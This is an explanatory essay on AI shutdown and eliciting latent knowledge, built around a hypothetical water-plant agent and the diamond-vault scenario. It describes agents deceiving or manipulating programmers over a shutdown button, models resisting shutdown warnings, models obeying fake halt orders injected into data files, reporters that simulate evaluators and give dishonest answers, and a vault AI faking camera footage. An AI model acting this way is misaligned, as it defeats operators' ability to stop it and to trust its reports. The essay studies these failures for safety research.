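# Can a trained reporter tell us whether an AI agent believes its operators want to stop it?

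## What is the problem of reading operators' wishes from an agent?

The shutdown problem in AI safety is how to build an agent that stops when the people in charge of it want it to stop, and otherwise does its work. An agent here is a software system that pursues goals over many steps with little supervision. The best-known proposals tie shutdown to a signal such as a button. Others tie it to what people want, so the designer has to find out what the agent believes those people want. This raises a second problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is getting an AI system to report what it believes about matters that its questioners cannot check themselves.

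Suppose an AI agent runs a water-treatment plant overnight. At 2:10 a.m. its operators, the people entitled to stop it, conclude from laboratory results that it has been adding too much chlorine, and they decide to stop it. One of them sends the message, but a relay server has failed and the message sits in a queue. Nobody has pressed the agent's stop button, and nothing in its inbox mentions stopping. But the agent also reads the staff rota, and at 2:30 it sees that somebody has just called in two engineers to work the dosing pumps by hand.

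An agent that obeys messages keeps dosing, but one that stops when its operators want it to would stop if it could infer their wish from the information about the rota and the chlorine.

### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its standard form. They called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, and they took the shutdown button as the smallest case worth studying. Their agents maximise expected utility, which means that they score every possible outcome and choose the action with the best probability-weighted score. A good scoring rule, they proposed, should meet at least five requirements:

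1. If someone presses the shutdown button, the agent shuts down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build helpers and successors only insofar as these obey shutdown commands too.
5. The rest of the time it pursues its ordinary goal.

The second and third requirements are in tension, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent scores 10 if it finishes its work and 4 if it shuts down on request, and there is a one-half chance that its programmers press the shutdown button. Its expected score is 7. If it can deceive its programmers in a way that lowers its score for finishing to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%, its expected score rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4, or 8.5, so it deceives them. If the score for shutting down is 20 instead of 4, the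 agent does better by giving up a point of work to alarm its programmers into pressing the button. Soares and colleagues proved that for any manipulation of either kind, there is a shutdown score low enough, or high enough, that the agent gains by using it. Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong proposed, adjusts the agent's scores so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing shutdown.

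Researchers disagree about how often real agents would resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the case for widespread resistance rests on unstated assumptions about what else an agent values, and on limited experiments. In the most thorough of these, three of thirteen leading models kept working past a shutdown warning at least 88% of the time. A team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. Thorstad also replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request and drops the rule against causing requests. An agent whose actions are about to end in catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown, which the rule would forbid.

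The night at the plant is a problem for both views. The agent there may be willing to stop, and it would stop if it received the message.

### Why a button is a poor trigger

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, calls an agent shutdownable "just in case it shuts down when we want it to shut down". The definition doesn't mention a button. Thornley introduces one afterwards as a way to make an agent shutdownable, and lists what that would take: the button always works, the right people always have it, and the agent always responds to it.

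All of that can fail in ordinary ways. A wire can break, somebody can lean on the panel, or an intruder can press the button. In one scenario from the online post *Stop button*, hostile aliens press it. The agent can also interfere. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains why a programmer cannot simply write a shutdown function into the code. An agent that still pursues its old goal and can edit its own code will work out that the function makes the goal harder to reach, and will delete it.

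In current systems, a signal to stop can already differ from what the operators want. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off recordings of AI agents at work at chosen points, inserted a request to stop, and observed what seven models did next. In one set of runs, on command-line tasks, the request arrived as plain text that the model couldn't verify. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 47.5% of the time and Fable 5 23% of the time, compared with 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then put one of the same wordings, an announcement that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt, inside data files that the agents read while working. Stopping was a mistake in this test, but Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Fable 5 stopped in one and Qwen in none.

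The same sentence expressed an operator's wish in one place and a stranger's trick in another, and most models that were good at following it when it was the operator's wish also tended to follow it when it was a trick. DeepSeek V4 Pro was an exception and did fairly well on both tests, though there were only thirty-two cases per model.

Giving the models a way to verify the sender's signature cut Fable 5's failures on the same tasks to zero and Qwen's to 11.7%. The reason the models gave most often for the remaining failures was that the request looked suspicious, though Biyani and colleagues warn that a stated reason may not be the real one. But a signature shows only who sent a message. It doesn't help when a message is stuck on a relay server, or when the sender of a genuine order has since changed their mind.

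The shutdown trigger is the variable in the agent's world model whose value decides whether the agent should shut down. It could be the button press or the operators' wish, W, which is whether the operators, with their current beliefs, want the agent stopped. (The informed wish, W*, is whether they would want it stopped if they knew the relevant facts the agent knows.) W looks like the better choice, because with W as the trigger, a broken wire no longer keeps the agent running and an intruder's press no longer stops it.

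Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, distinguish two ways people can keep control of an agent's shutdown: the agent follows their informed instructions, or it knows what they want without instruction. The first requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. The paper illustrates the problem with the second using a chatbot that manipulates its user and does the opposite of whatever the user then asks, yet always shuts down when it should because it has worked out what the user really values. Although the bot shuts down correctly, the user can't control it through instructions, and it would keep inverting them even if the user came to care simply about being obeyed. An agent of the second kind is only as safe as its estimate of what people want, so someone needs to be able to inspect that estimate.

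### A causal model of the wish

A causal model helps to keep the pieces apart. It consists of variables joined by arrows, and an arrow means that the first variable directly influences the second. Four variables will do for the plant:

agent's conduct → operators' beliefs → wish (W) → button press

When the agent adds too much chlorine, the laboratory results change what the operators believe. Their new belief makes them want to stop the agent, and that wish leads one of them to press the button or send a message, which can count as a press here. This chain is a simplification. If the agent can jam the button, the chain needs an extra arrow directly from the agent's conduct to the press. A press can also have causes outside the chain, such as the leaning elbow or the intruder.

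Unlike a table of correlations, such a model also shows what happens when somebody interferes. If an intruder forces the button down, the press changes but the wish, which is upstream, does not. If someone forges the laboratory results, the operators' beliefs change, and the wish and the press change with them. This is why the choice of trigger matters. An agent with the press as its trigger may have reason to tamper with the last arrow. With W as its trigger, it gains nothing by cutting the wire, but its own conduct comes first in the chain, so it can still alter the wish by altering what the operators believe. Soares and colleagues already counted psychological manipulation of the programmers among the dangers of an ordinary button, and moving the trigger upstream does not remove that danger.

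It also makes the trigger harder to find. A sensor can register a button press, but the wish to press it is a latent variable, which someone has to infer from observations. The proposal in *Stop button* depends on the agent's world model being modular enough for its designers to pick out the variable that stands for a human wanting to press the button. If they pick the wrong one, the agent will respond to something other than that wish.

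The agent could infer the wish from evidence other than a stop signal, as another example with invented numbers shows. Knowing that there have been complaints about the water, the agent starts with a 30% chance that its operators want it stopped. If they do, a stop signal should reach it 90% of the time. If they do not, a stray signal arrives 1% of the time. No signal has come, which lowers the 30% to about 4%. The agent then reads the rota and sees that engineers have been called in. Operators who want it stopped would do this 80% of the time, and other operators 2% of the time. Assuming that the callout and the signal are independent once the wish is fixed, the probability rises to about 63%, whereas an agent that watched only the button would still be at 4%.

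*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines "latent" relative to someone making a decision. Whatever that party has immediate access to is observable, and everything else is latent. In the paper's example, astronomers inferred the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet stayed latent for all of them until one night in September 1846, when Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in Berlin. It then became observable for Galle but remained latent for colleagues without the telescope.

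At the plant, W is latent for the agent, which has to infer it from rotas and silences, and for an outside contractor reading the logs. The operators have much more direct access to W, since the wish is theirs. The agent's estimate of W, 63%, is a separate quantity. It is latent for every human in the story, including the operators, because it exists only as some pattern of numbers inside the agent's neural network, and nobody can read the estimate from that pattern.

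### Asking the agent

The obvious approach is to ask the agent. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) supplied most of the vocabulary for discussing this approach. It divides the system into a predictor, which models the world and forecasts what sensors will show, and a reporter, which is added to the predictor and learns to answer questions using its internal state. A labeller, who may be one of the operators, answers a set of training questions, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labeller's. The labeller works from the record, which is whatever a person can see of the situation, such as video, messages and logs.

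The hoped-for reporter is a direct translator, which answers with what the predictor believes, put into human concepts. Christiano and colleagues fear getting a human simulator instead, which answers with what a human would judge from the record. Friedl and colleagues call this second kind an evaluation simulator, since something other than a person may mark the answers during training.

A direct translator reports the agent's opinion even when that opinion is mistaken, so its answers are honest but not always true. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the agent's own model. With the predictor at 63%, the honest answer to a yes-or-no question about the operators' wish is yes. If the engineers had come for an unrelated repair and the operators had not wanted to stop the agent, that answer would have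 been false but still honest.

Reading the operators' wish from the predictor may take some translation, because the predictor may not represent the wish as a single variable. It might instead track thousands of quantities related to door locks, typing speeds and who telephones whom, and use them to forecast the night's events very well. Such a difference between the predictor's concepts and human ones is called an ontology mismatch. Christiano and colleagues limit their goal to narrow elicitation, which covers only questions that humans already understand and whose answers are unambiguous once the facts are known, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault.

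At half past two, the record at the plant consists of an empty inbox, an untouched button and a video of pumps running smoothly. A labeller with only this record would say that the operators are content. The predictor has also processed the rota, and it puts the probability that they want the agent stopped at 63%. Someone asks the reporter whether the operators want the agent stopped, and it answers no. The reporter could be a human simulator, answering as the labeller would from the empty inbox. It could just as well be a direct translator attached to a predictor that had missed the rota. The person asking cannot see the 63%, so they cannot tell whether the answer gives the predictor's view or the labeller's.

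## How can training produce a reporter that simulates human judgement?

The reporter at the water plant learned from a labeller's answers, and a labeller can answer only from the record. Christiano and colleagues use a story about guarding a diamond to explain what can go wrong. Their case is simpler than the water plant case because it concerns where the diamond is, rather than what somebody wants.

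### The diamond vault

The diamond sits on a pedestal in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and computer-controlled machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates it. The system's predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. The system generates forecast videos for many sequences, people rate the videos, and the vault carries out a sequence whose video looks good to them.

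Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might trap the thief, while another might let the thief leave with the diamond and feed the camera a picture of it. The forecast videos look the same, so they get the same rating. If faking the picture is easier than stopping the thief, a long enough search will probably find a sequence that fakes it.

The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, since a clever enough plan might defeat the new cameras too, leaving the owner in an arms race with their own security system. They start instead from the fact that the predictor correctly forecast the false picture, so it must have taken the tampering into account somewhere in its internal state. If the owner could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get an answer drawn from that state, they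 could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

The obvious way to train the reporter, which Christiano and colleagues take as their baseline, is to use only cases that people can judge. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything it does, and any tampering with the sensors is clumsy enough for anyone to notice. Labellers answer questions about these cases, and the reporter learns from their answers, in the hope that it will also answer correctly about cases no labeller could judge.

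There is some basis for this hope. The predictor already has to infer what is going on, and putting the result into words might be the most natural way to answer questions about it. An earlier online post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, reports its author's impression, from seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, that a large fraction of those optimistic about alignment expect to make something like this work.

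### What each reporter computes

To see how the baseline could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor uses a Bayes net, which is a set of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable given the variables that point to it. The vault's net has variables for the action sequence, the first part of the video and the second part. Its other variables can represent anything from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the actions and the first part of the video at their known values, then computes the probabilities of everything else, including the second part of the video, which it has to predict.

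The labellers have their own Bayes net, with different variables. They see the actions and both parts of the video, and infer the other variables from these.

A direct translator converts values in the predictor's net into values in the human one. Suppose the predictor has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, whereas people have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the human variable to match. A human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor's net and predicts what a person who had seen them would conclude.

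Another post, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, puts this into formulas. Let q be the question and v the observations, here the video. P(s | v) is the probability that the human model gives to each possible history s of the world after seeing v. P′(s′ | v) is the same thing for the AI's model, which describes histories in its own terms. The function c converts the AI's terms into human ones, and Answer turns a set of probabilities into a reply. The reporters then compute:

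direct translator: Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | v)))

human simulator: Answer(q, P(s | v))

The AI's own probabilities, P′, are missing from the simulator's formula. All that it needs from the predictor is the video.

The direct translator and the human simulator can give opposite answers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a sequence of actions includes a step that freezes the camera's picture. The predictor's net includes the camera's electronics and gives a 95% probability that the diamond is gone, so the direct translator answers that it is gone. A labeller sees the same step in the list of actions but doesn't know what it does. Before watching the video, the labeller thinks there is a 97% chance that the diamond will stay, a 2.9% chance that somebody will take it in plain view, and a 0.1% chance that somebody will take it behind a false picture. The video shows a diamond, which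 rules out a theft in plain view. The remaining odds are 97 to 0.1, so the labeller is 99.9% sure that the diamond is there, and the human simulator answers that it is.

Here is what the reporters answer when somebody asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays (training case) | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
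| A thief takes it in plain view (training case) | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a frozen picture (after training) | Diamond | No | Yes |

The Alignment Research Center, which published the vault scenario, makes a similar comparison in *ELK prize results*. It compares a world where the diamond is safe with one where a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. The video is the same in both, so a human simulator has to give the same answer.

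Even a perfect direct translator leaves things out. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* points out that if the AI's model includes bacteria and the human model doesn't, the function c has to drop them. People will then hear that Alice is sick and that sickness is unpredictable, even though the AI's model includes the cause.

### Why training doesn't separate them

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how poorly the reporter answers. In each round the program picks a case, a labeller asks a question about it, the reporter answers from the predictor's internal state, and the labeller gives the answer a penalty. The actual diamond affects this calculation only through what the labeller believes about it.

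Suppose that in 50 of 10,000 training cases, the thief has left a glass copy on the pedestal, which fools the labeller every time. A direct translator attached to a good predictor correctly answers that the diamond has gone, and is penalised in all 50. A human simulator gives the same answer as the labeller and is penalised in none of them, so training favours the simulator. This happens only because the labeller's errors follow a pattern. If the labeller had instead pressed the wrong key 50 times at random, neither reporter could have predicted when, and both would have been penalised about equally.

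Christiano and colleagues think developers can probably deal with such errors. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better, so the translator would lose points only where people are confidently wrong. An error rate well below one in 10,000 is also tolerable if training needs only 10,000 examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, considers errors in the data a more serious obstacle for very powerful systems than they do.

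If the labeller judges every training case correctly, the translator, which reports the facts, and the simulator, which predicts the labeller's judgement, give the same answers. Both have zero loss, and adding more cases of the same kind doesn't change that. Which one training produces then depends on the training method's inductive bias, which is its tendency to find one solution rather than another when both fit the data equally well.

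It is hard to tell which reporter this bias would favour. A direct translator can use what the predictor has already computed, which sounds simpler than imitating a person's whole way of reasoning. But the translator needs the function c, which may be very complicated, while a simulator needs only a description of how people think the world behaves and what they would see.

Christiano and colleagues wrote both reporters as short programs for the Game of Life, a toy world in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. The predictor models every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that covers five cells and moves diagonally. When asked whether that object is at a certain place and time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the cell histories that have the right pattern there. The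 human simulator converts each history into block counts and works out which objects a person would infer from them.

The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for every object, so its program grows in proportion to the size of the objects. The simulator has to store only how people expect objects to behave, so its program grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator can be the shorter program, and a training method that favors simple solutions would find it first.

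The predictor may also have learned a model of people because its main task requires one. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* notes that a reporter could then reuse that model to guess what the labeller will say. Christiano and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on this, because a reporter could learn to imitate people even if the predictor had no model of them.

Christiano and colleagues accept that real people and neural networks are much messier than Bayes nets. But they want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, so they reject any method that fails for even one possible predictor. They also doubt that messiness would make an honest reporter easier to train. We can't tell from their argument how often training would produce a simulator in practice, which has to be tested by experiment. Researchers have proposed penalties and harder training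 cases to make an honest reporter more likely.

The choice of reporter matters a lot once the owner uses its answers to screen plans. A human simulator approves any plan that would fool a person, and the vault searches through many plans for one that gets approval. Plans that would fool a person might be rare among all possible plans but common among those the search selects.

### Honesty as a formula

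Christiano and colleagues argue from examples, and in June 2026 Friedl and colleagues turned the argument into theorems using causal influence diagrams. A causal influence diagram is a Bayes net whose arrows represent causes. One of its variables is an agent's decision, and another is the agent's score. Here the decision, D, is the agent's answer to a question about some fact, Y. A single agent both models the world and answers the question, so there is no separate reporter.

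A policy is a rule for what to answer given each thing the agent might observe. In this framework, an agent is something that produces a policy for every set of circumstances it might face. Developers train an agent using a scoring rule and an algorithm that uses scored examples to produce a new agent. The scoring rule can depend only on what the developers can observe.

Friedl and colleagues use two diagrams, one for how the world really works and one for how the agent takes it to work. This turns their definition of an honest answer into a formula. If Pᴬ stands for probability according to the agent's own diagram, and o for everything the agent observes, then the answer y is honest when

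Pᴬ(Y = y | o) ≥ Pᴬ(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ.

Under this definition, an honest answer is the agent's best guess, however confident the agent is. An agent that is 51% sure the diamond is gone gives the same honest answer as one that is 99% sure.

An honest answer can be false because the speaker lacks information or has a bad model of the world. Friedl and colleagues illustrate both cases with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and makes a wrong call when they are wrong, though nobody with the same information could have done better. Another has perfect linesmen, and so all the information needed, but overrules a correct report because of a mistaken belief that somebody has bribed them.

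### When honest answers are also true

Theorem 4.1 gives conditions that rule out both kinds of mistake. If the agent's observations are always enough to settle Y, it can't make the unlucky referee's mistake, and if it is also capable enough, it can't make the suspicious referee's either. Its best guess about Y is then always true, and the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

In the theorem, an agent is "capable enough" if its regret, the expected score it loses compared with the best possible policy, stays below some threshold across a large family of changes to the environment. Each change sets a variable to a fixed value or alters its value by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables. The family also includes random mixtures of these changes.

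The proof relies on *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which shows that an agent that copes with all these changes must have learned an approximately correct causal model. The paper does this by reconstructing the model from the agent's choices. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 50%. An experimenter tells it that a machine will make rain with some probability and will otherwise leave the weather alone. As the experimenter raises that probability, the agent starts to take the umbrella at 37.5%. If r is the natural chance of rain, then 0.375 + 0.625 × r = 0.5 at this point, so the experimenter can infer from the agent's switch that r is 20%.

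Richens and Everitt prove that somebody who observed an optimal agent under every such mixture could recover all the causes of its score in this way, including which variable influences which. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities may be off by a small amount that grows in proportion to its regret.

If the observations determine Y, the correct model assigns the true value a probability of 1. A capable agent's model can differ from the correct one only by a small amount. Once that amount is below one-half, the agent's model assigns the true value a probability above one-half, so the true value is the agent's best guess.

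The theorem also inherits some restrictions from Richens and Everitt. The best policy has to depend on the circumstances, because an agent that could do best by always doing the same thing wouldn't need to model anything. The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the world that its score depends on. Classifying pictures meets this condition, but controlling the pumps at the plant doesn't. Neither does giving an answer that leads to a shutdown, if the score depends on what happens next. Friedl and colleagues cite a partial extension by Ceriscioli and Mohan to cases where the decision does affect those parts of the world. The result holds for almost all environments, but in some finely balanced ones, a variable changes how widely another one varies without changing its average. The variable then doesn't affect the best choice, so we can't learn about it from the agent's choices.

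Within these limits, the theorem implies that developers who can check the facts can reward honest answers by rewarding true ones. This also works for agents that aren't capable enough for the theorem to apply, since an agent rewarded for true answers does best by giving its best guess. But developers turn to ELK for answers about facts they can't check.

### What happens when the evaluator is fallible

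Friedl and colleagues therefore add an evaluator to the diagram to play the labeller's role. The evaluator forms its own best guess about Y and gives the agent a point if the agent's answer matches. An evaluation simulator always answers with the evaluator's guess.

Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator that makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the best guess about the fact differs from the best guess about what the evaluator will say. In the glass copy example, suppose a scale under the pedestal records a lighter object, but the evaluator never looks at the scale. The agent can tell from the reading that the diamond is probably gone, and it can also tell that the evaluator will think the diamond is there. It gets a point only for agreeing with the evaluator, so an agent with the best possible score says the diamond is there. Because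 such an agent has an accurate model of the world, it doesn't believe its own answer. Friedl and colleagues conclude that every robustly capable agent, meaning one whose policy is optimal in all the training circumstances, is a dishonest evaluation simulator.

This is stronger than Christiano and colleagues' point that training would prefer a simulator if labellers make errors, because it implies that no robustly capable agent is honest. But it applies only to agents that get the best possible score. An agent that loses a few points by being honest about glass copies is not optimal, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, and if the mistakes are rare, training may not discourage it much. The last step of the proof also relies on the result about causal models, which requires the agent to do well under a very wide range of changes. An agent trained on a narrow set of cases might have a poor model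 of the world, and it could give the evaluator's answer because it believed that answer.

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator that is always right during training but would be wrong in some circumstances outside it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who labels code as correct or faulty. All the training labels are right, but the agent later has to judge code that somebody has written to hide its faults, and the engineer would miss them.

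The proof compares two scoring rules. One gives a point for the best guess about whether the code works, and the other gives a point for matching the engineer. Both rules reward the same answers throughout training, so an agent that is optimal under one is optimal under the other. An agent that aims to match the engineer everywhere, including outside training, therefore does perfectly in training. If the training strategy doesn't favour some perfect agents over others, it may produce this one. When asked about the code with hidden faults, this agent answers that the code is correct, as the engineer would.

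The argument for Theorem 5.2 doesn't use Richens and Everitt's result, so the theorem avoids that result's restrictions. The theorem is a special case of a more general lemma about goal misgeneralisation, where an agent remains competent in new circumstances but pursues a goal that only happened to fit its training. If two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere, a strategy that might produce any agent that does well in training might produce one with the wrong goal.

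### What the impossibility result leaves open

Friedl and colleagues describe Theorem 5.2 as an impossibility theorem. It shows that a developer who trains only on feedback about behaviour cannot be sure of getting an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't give the probability of getting a simulator instead, which could be 90% or one in a million.

The theorem also applies only to training strategies that are indifferent between robustly capable agents. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it might produce either, so indifference depends partly on what the developers know. The proof doesn't rule out someone showing that gradient descent, the standard method for reducing the loss, reliably finds direct translators. If someone did, training by gradient descent would no longer be indifferent, and the theorem would not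 apply to it.

Another way to get around the theorem is to select agents by what happens inside them. The code-judging agents behave identically in training, but one might compute its answers from its model of the program and the other from its model of the engineer. A developer who could see the difference could keep the honest agent and discard the other. Friedl and colleagues propose this as future work, using feedback from interpretability methods, which are techniques for working out what a neural network is computing. The penalties that Christiano and colleagues consider are attempts at the same thing, since they depend on a reporter's structure and computation as well as its answers.

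The theorems also leave out the translation problem, which is learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *ARC's first technical report*, the announcement of Christiano and colleagues' work, describes this as the core difficulty. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the real environment, and that developers and agent share a language in which each question clearly refers to one of those variables. An honest agent then only has to look up the variable and give its most probable value.

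This affects the theorems differently. Theorem 5.2 shows that feedback cannot guarantee honesty even when there is nothing to translate, and having to learn a translation as well is unlikely to make honesty easier to guarantee. Theorem 4.1 may not apply, because its definition of an honest answer requires the agent's model to contain the variable the question is about. If the predictor at the plant tracks door locks and typing speeds but has no variable for what the operators want, there is no Y to use in the formula.

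## What changes when the question is about the operators' own wish?

If the predictor at the plant does have a variable for whether the operators want the agent stopped, a reporter could look it up, much as a reporter in the vault could look up the diamond. But the diamond is an object, separate from the opinion about it in a labeller's head. The operators' wish is also in someone's head, so an honest reporter and one that imitates the labeller both have to work out what a person thinks.

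Nobody seems to have published an analysis of ELK for questions about whether the operators want to stop the system. The definitions from Christiano and colleagues and from Friedl and colleagues still apply, but neither group discusses such a wish, so any conclusion about it is an inference from their work.

### Five quantities

At 2:30 a.m., a question about what the operators want could be about any of five things. We assume for now that the agent's sensors agree with the laboratory that there is too much chlorine.

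| Quantity | Meaning | Value at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Wish (W) | Whether the operators, with their current beliefs, want the agent stopped | Yes |
| Informed wish (W*) | Whether they would want it stopped if they knew the relevant facts the agent knows | Yes |
| Statement | What the operators have said or signalled | "Stop", in a message stuck in a queue |
| Verdict | What a labeller would judge about W from the record | No |
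| Predictor's probability for W | How likely the predictor takes it to be that the operators want a stop | 63% |

Each of these can change without the others. Suppose the laboratory has mixed up its bottles and the agent's sensors show a normal level of chlorine. The operators still want the agent stopped, so W is yes. But they would change their minds if they saw the sensor readings, so W* is no. Or suppose an operator who wants the agent stopped tells a colleague to leave it running, because she doesn't want an argument with her manager. Her message will probably mislead a labeller who reads it, but W stays the same.

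An honest reporter bases its answer on the 63%, so it answers yes to a yes-or-no question. Friedl and colleagues point out that a question about something uncertain can also be a request for a probability, and that the definition of honesty would then have to change. The probability may be more useful for deciding whether to stop a machine, since few operators would treat a 3% chance and a 45% chance alike.

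The difference between W and W* goes back to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a much more ambitious proposal about what a superintelligent AI should do on behalf of all humanity. Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

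W is like Fred's decision and W* is like his volition, except that W* only adds some facts to what the operators believe and leaves everything else about them alone. Yudkowsky also wants to work out what people would want if they thought faster, or were more like the people they wish they were. W* doesn't add all the facts, either. If a pipe has cracked and neither the agent nor the operators have noticed, the crack doesn't affect W*, although the operators would shut everything down if they found it.

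### Both reporters need a model of a person

When the question is about a diamond, a human simulator needs a model of how the labeller reasons, while a direct translator mostly needs to locate the predictor's information about diamonds. Several entrants to a 2022 Alignment Research Center competition tried to use this difference to detect simulators, treating a reporter as suspect if it contained a good model of a human. One suggestion was to train a second model to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's internal state. Others were to measure how much the reporter would have to change before it predicted people well, and to compare the reporter's structure with that of a model already known to predict people.

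An honest reporter could fail all of these tests if the question is about what the operators want. To say whether they want the agent stopped, the reporter has to use the predictor's estimate of what they believe and care about. The reporter's internal state would then also help predict what they will do next, such as whether one of them will drive to the plant.

Developers could narrow the test to look for a model of the labeller. That would be difficult if the labeller is a colleague of the operators with the same training, because a good model of the operators would also be a fairly good model of the labeller. It would be impossible if the labeller is one of the operators. The Alignment Research Center rejected these tests even for the diamond, arguing that a simulator could scramble its computations so that nobody could extract the human model from them.

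So it isn't enough to know whether a reporter uses a model of a human. What matters is whose mind it models, what information goes into the model, and what the reporter reads off at the end. If Pᴾ stands for the predictor's probabilities and Pᴸ for the labeller's, the reporters base their answers on:

direct translator: Pᴾ(W = yes | everything the predictor has processed)

human simulator: Pᴸ(W = yes | the record)

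The labeller is also thinking about the operators, which means that the simulator has to model one person's opinion of what other people want.

These probabilities can differ even when the labeller has the same information as the predictor. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams all its camera and laser-scanner data to a person. The person can't interpret the laser readings, so the drone's AI is much better at judging the shapes of nearby objects.

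The same could happen with the staff rota. Suppose somebody adds the rota to the record and it shows that an engineer was called in at night. The labeller and the predictor both start from the 4% estimate that remained after no stop signal arrived. The predictor treats a night callout as forty times as likely if the operators want the agent stopped as if they don't, so its estimate rises to 63%. The labeller thinks this plant calls in engineers all the time and treats a callout as only twice as likely, so the labeller's estimate rises to 8% and the labeller's verdict is still no.

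Friedl and colleagues' formula for the evaluator leaves out mistakes of this kind because it assumes the evaluator has a correct model of the world and lacks only information. They admit this is too optimistic, and suggest giving the evaluator a model of its own that could be wrong. For a question about a wish, that model would have to include the labeller's ideas about the operators. If labellers always underrated callouts, a reporter could learn that mistake, and training would reward it for simulating the labeller. Showing labellers more of the evidence therefore might not be enough to get good labels.

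### How people judge what is in another mind

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) built a working model of this sort of verdict in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*. They showed people animations of a character looking for keys in a maze. The keys were in closed boxes, and the character needed them to reach one of four gems. Viewers weren't told which gem the character wanted or what it believed about the boxes. They rated how likely various statements were to be true, such as that the character believed box 3 was empty.

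The researchers' model goes through the possible combinations of goal, initial beliefs and key locations. For each one, it calculates how likely the character would have been to make the moves that viewers saw, and it gives more weight to the combinations that make those moves likely. When the character walked away from box 3, for example, both the model and the viewers gave a higher score to the statement that the character thought the box was empty. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the viewers' average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation fell to 0.10 in a version of the model that assumed the character already knew where all the keys were.

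This model resembles a human simulator because Ying and colleagues tuned it to match the viewers' ratings. The character was a cartoon whose moves they had planned, so it had no real beliefs for the model to match instead. The fall to 0.10 suggests that a reporter couldn't imitate a labeller's judgements about the operators very well unless it allowed for the operators being mistaken. A direct translator has to allow for that too, so developers who found a reporter reasoning about somebody's false beliefs still wouldn't know which kind of reporter they had.

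It may be more useful to look at where the reporter gets its answer. The online post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that a human simulator is a problem because it reasons on its own instead of looking at the predictor, so its answers can't benefit from the predictor's better understanding of the world. A reporter that takes only the record from the predictor would be suspect whether the question was about diamonds or the operators' wishes.

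This works less well if the predictor has its own model of the labeller. To forecast a night at the plant, the predictor may have estimated both what the operators want and what the contractor who reads the logs thinks they want. A reporter could then look up the contractor's opinion without reasoning for itself. It would differ from a direct translator only in which of the two variables it reads, and those variables have the same value in most training cases.

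A reporter might also confuse what the operators want with what they say. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-range forecasts using unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through societies, without referring to any individual's beliefs or preferences. It should still be able to predict what individuals say. The operators' next message might then be much easier to find in the AI than their wish, and a reporter might learn to use the message instead.

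### When an operator is also the labeller

Christiano and colleagues call the person who runs the vault the "operator". In one of their strategies, a trusted operator controls the machinery by hand, tries to fool human observers, and then answers the training questions, which provides the labels. The idea is that people understand their own plans better than observers do. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and builds a plan around number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds that nobody has exploited them, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, and training penalises it.

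Christiano and colleagues don't think this solves ELK. A reporter that checked for all hundred weaknesses would agree with the labels every time but still miss an attack that relied on physics unknown to any human.

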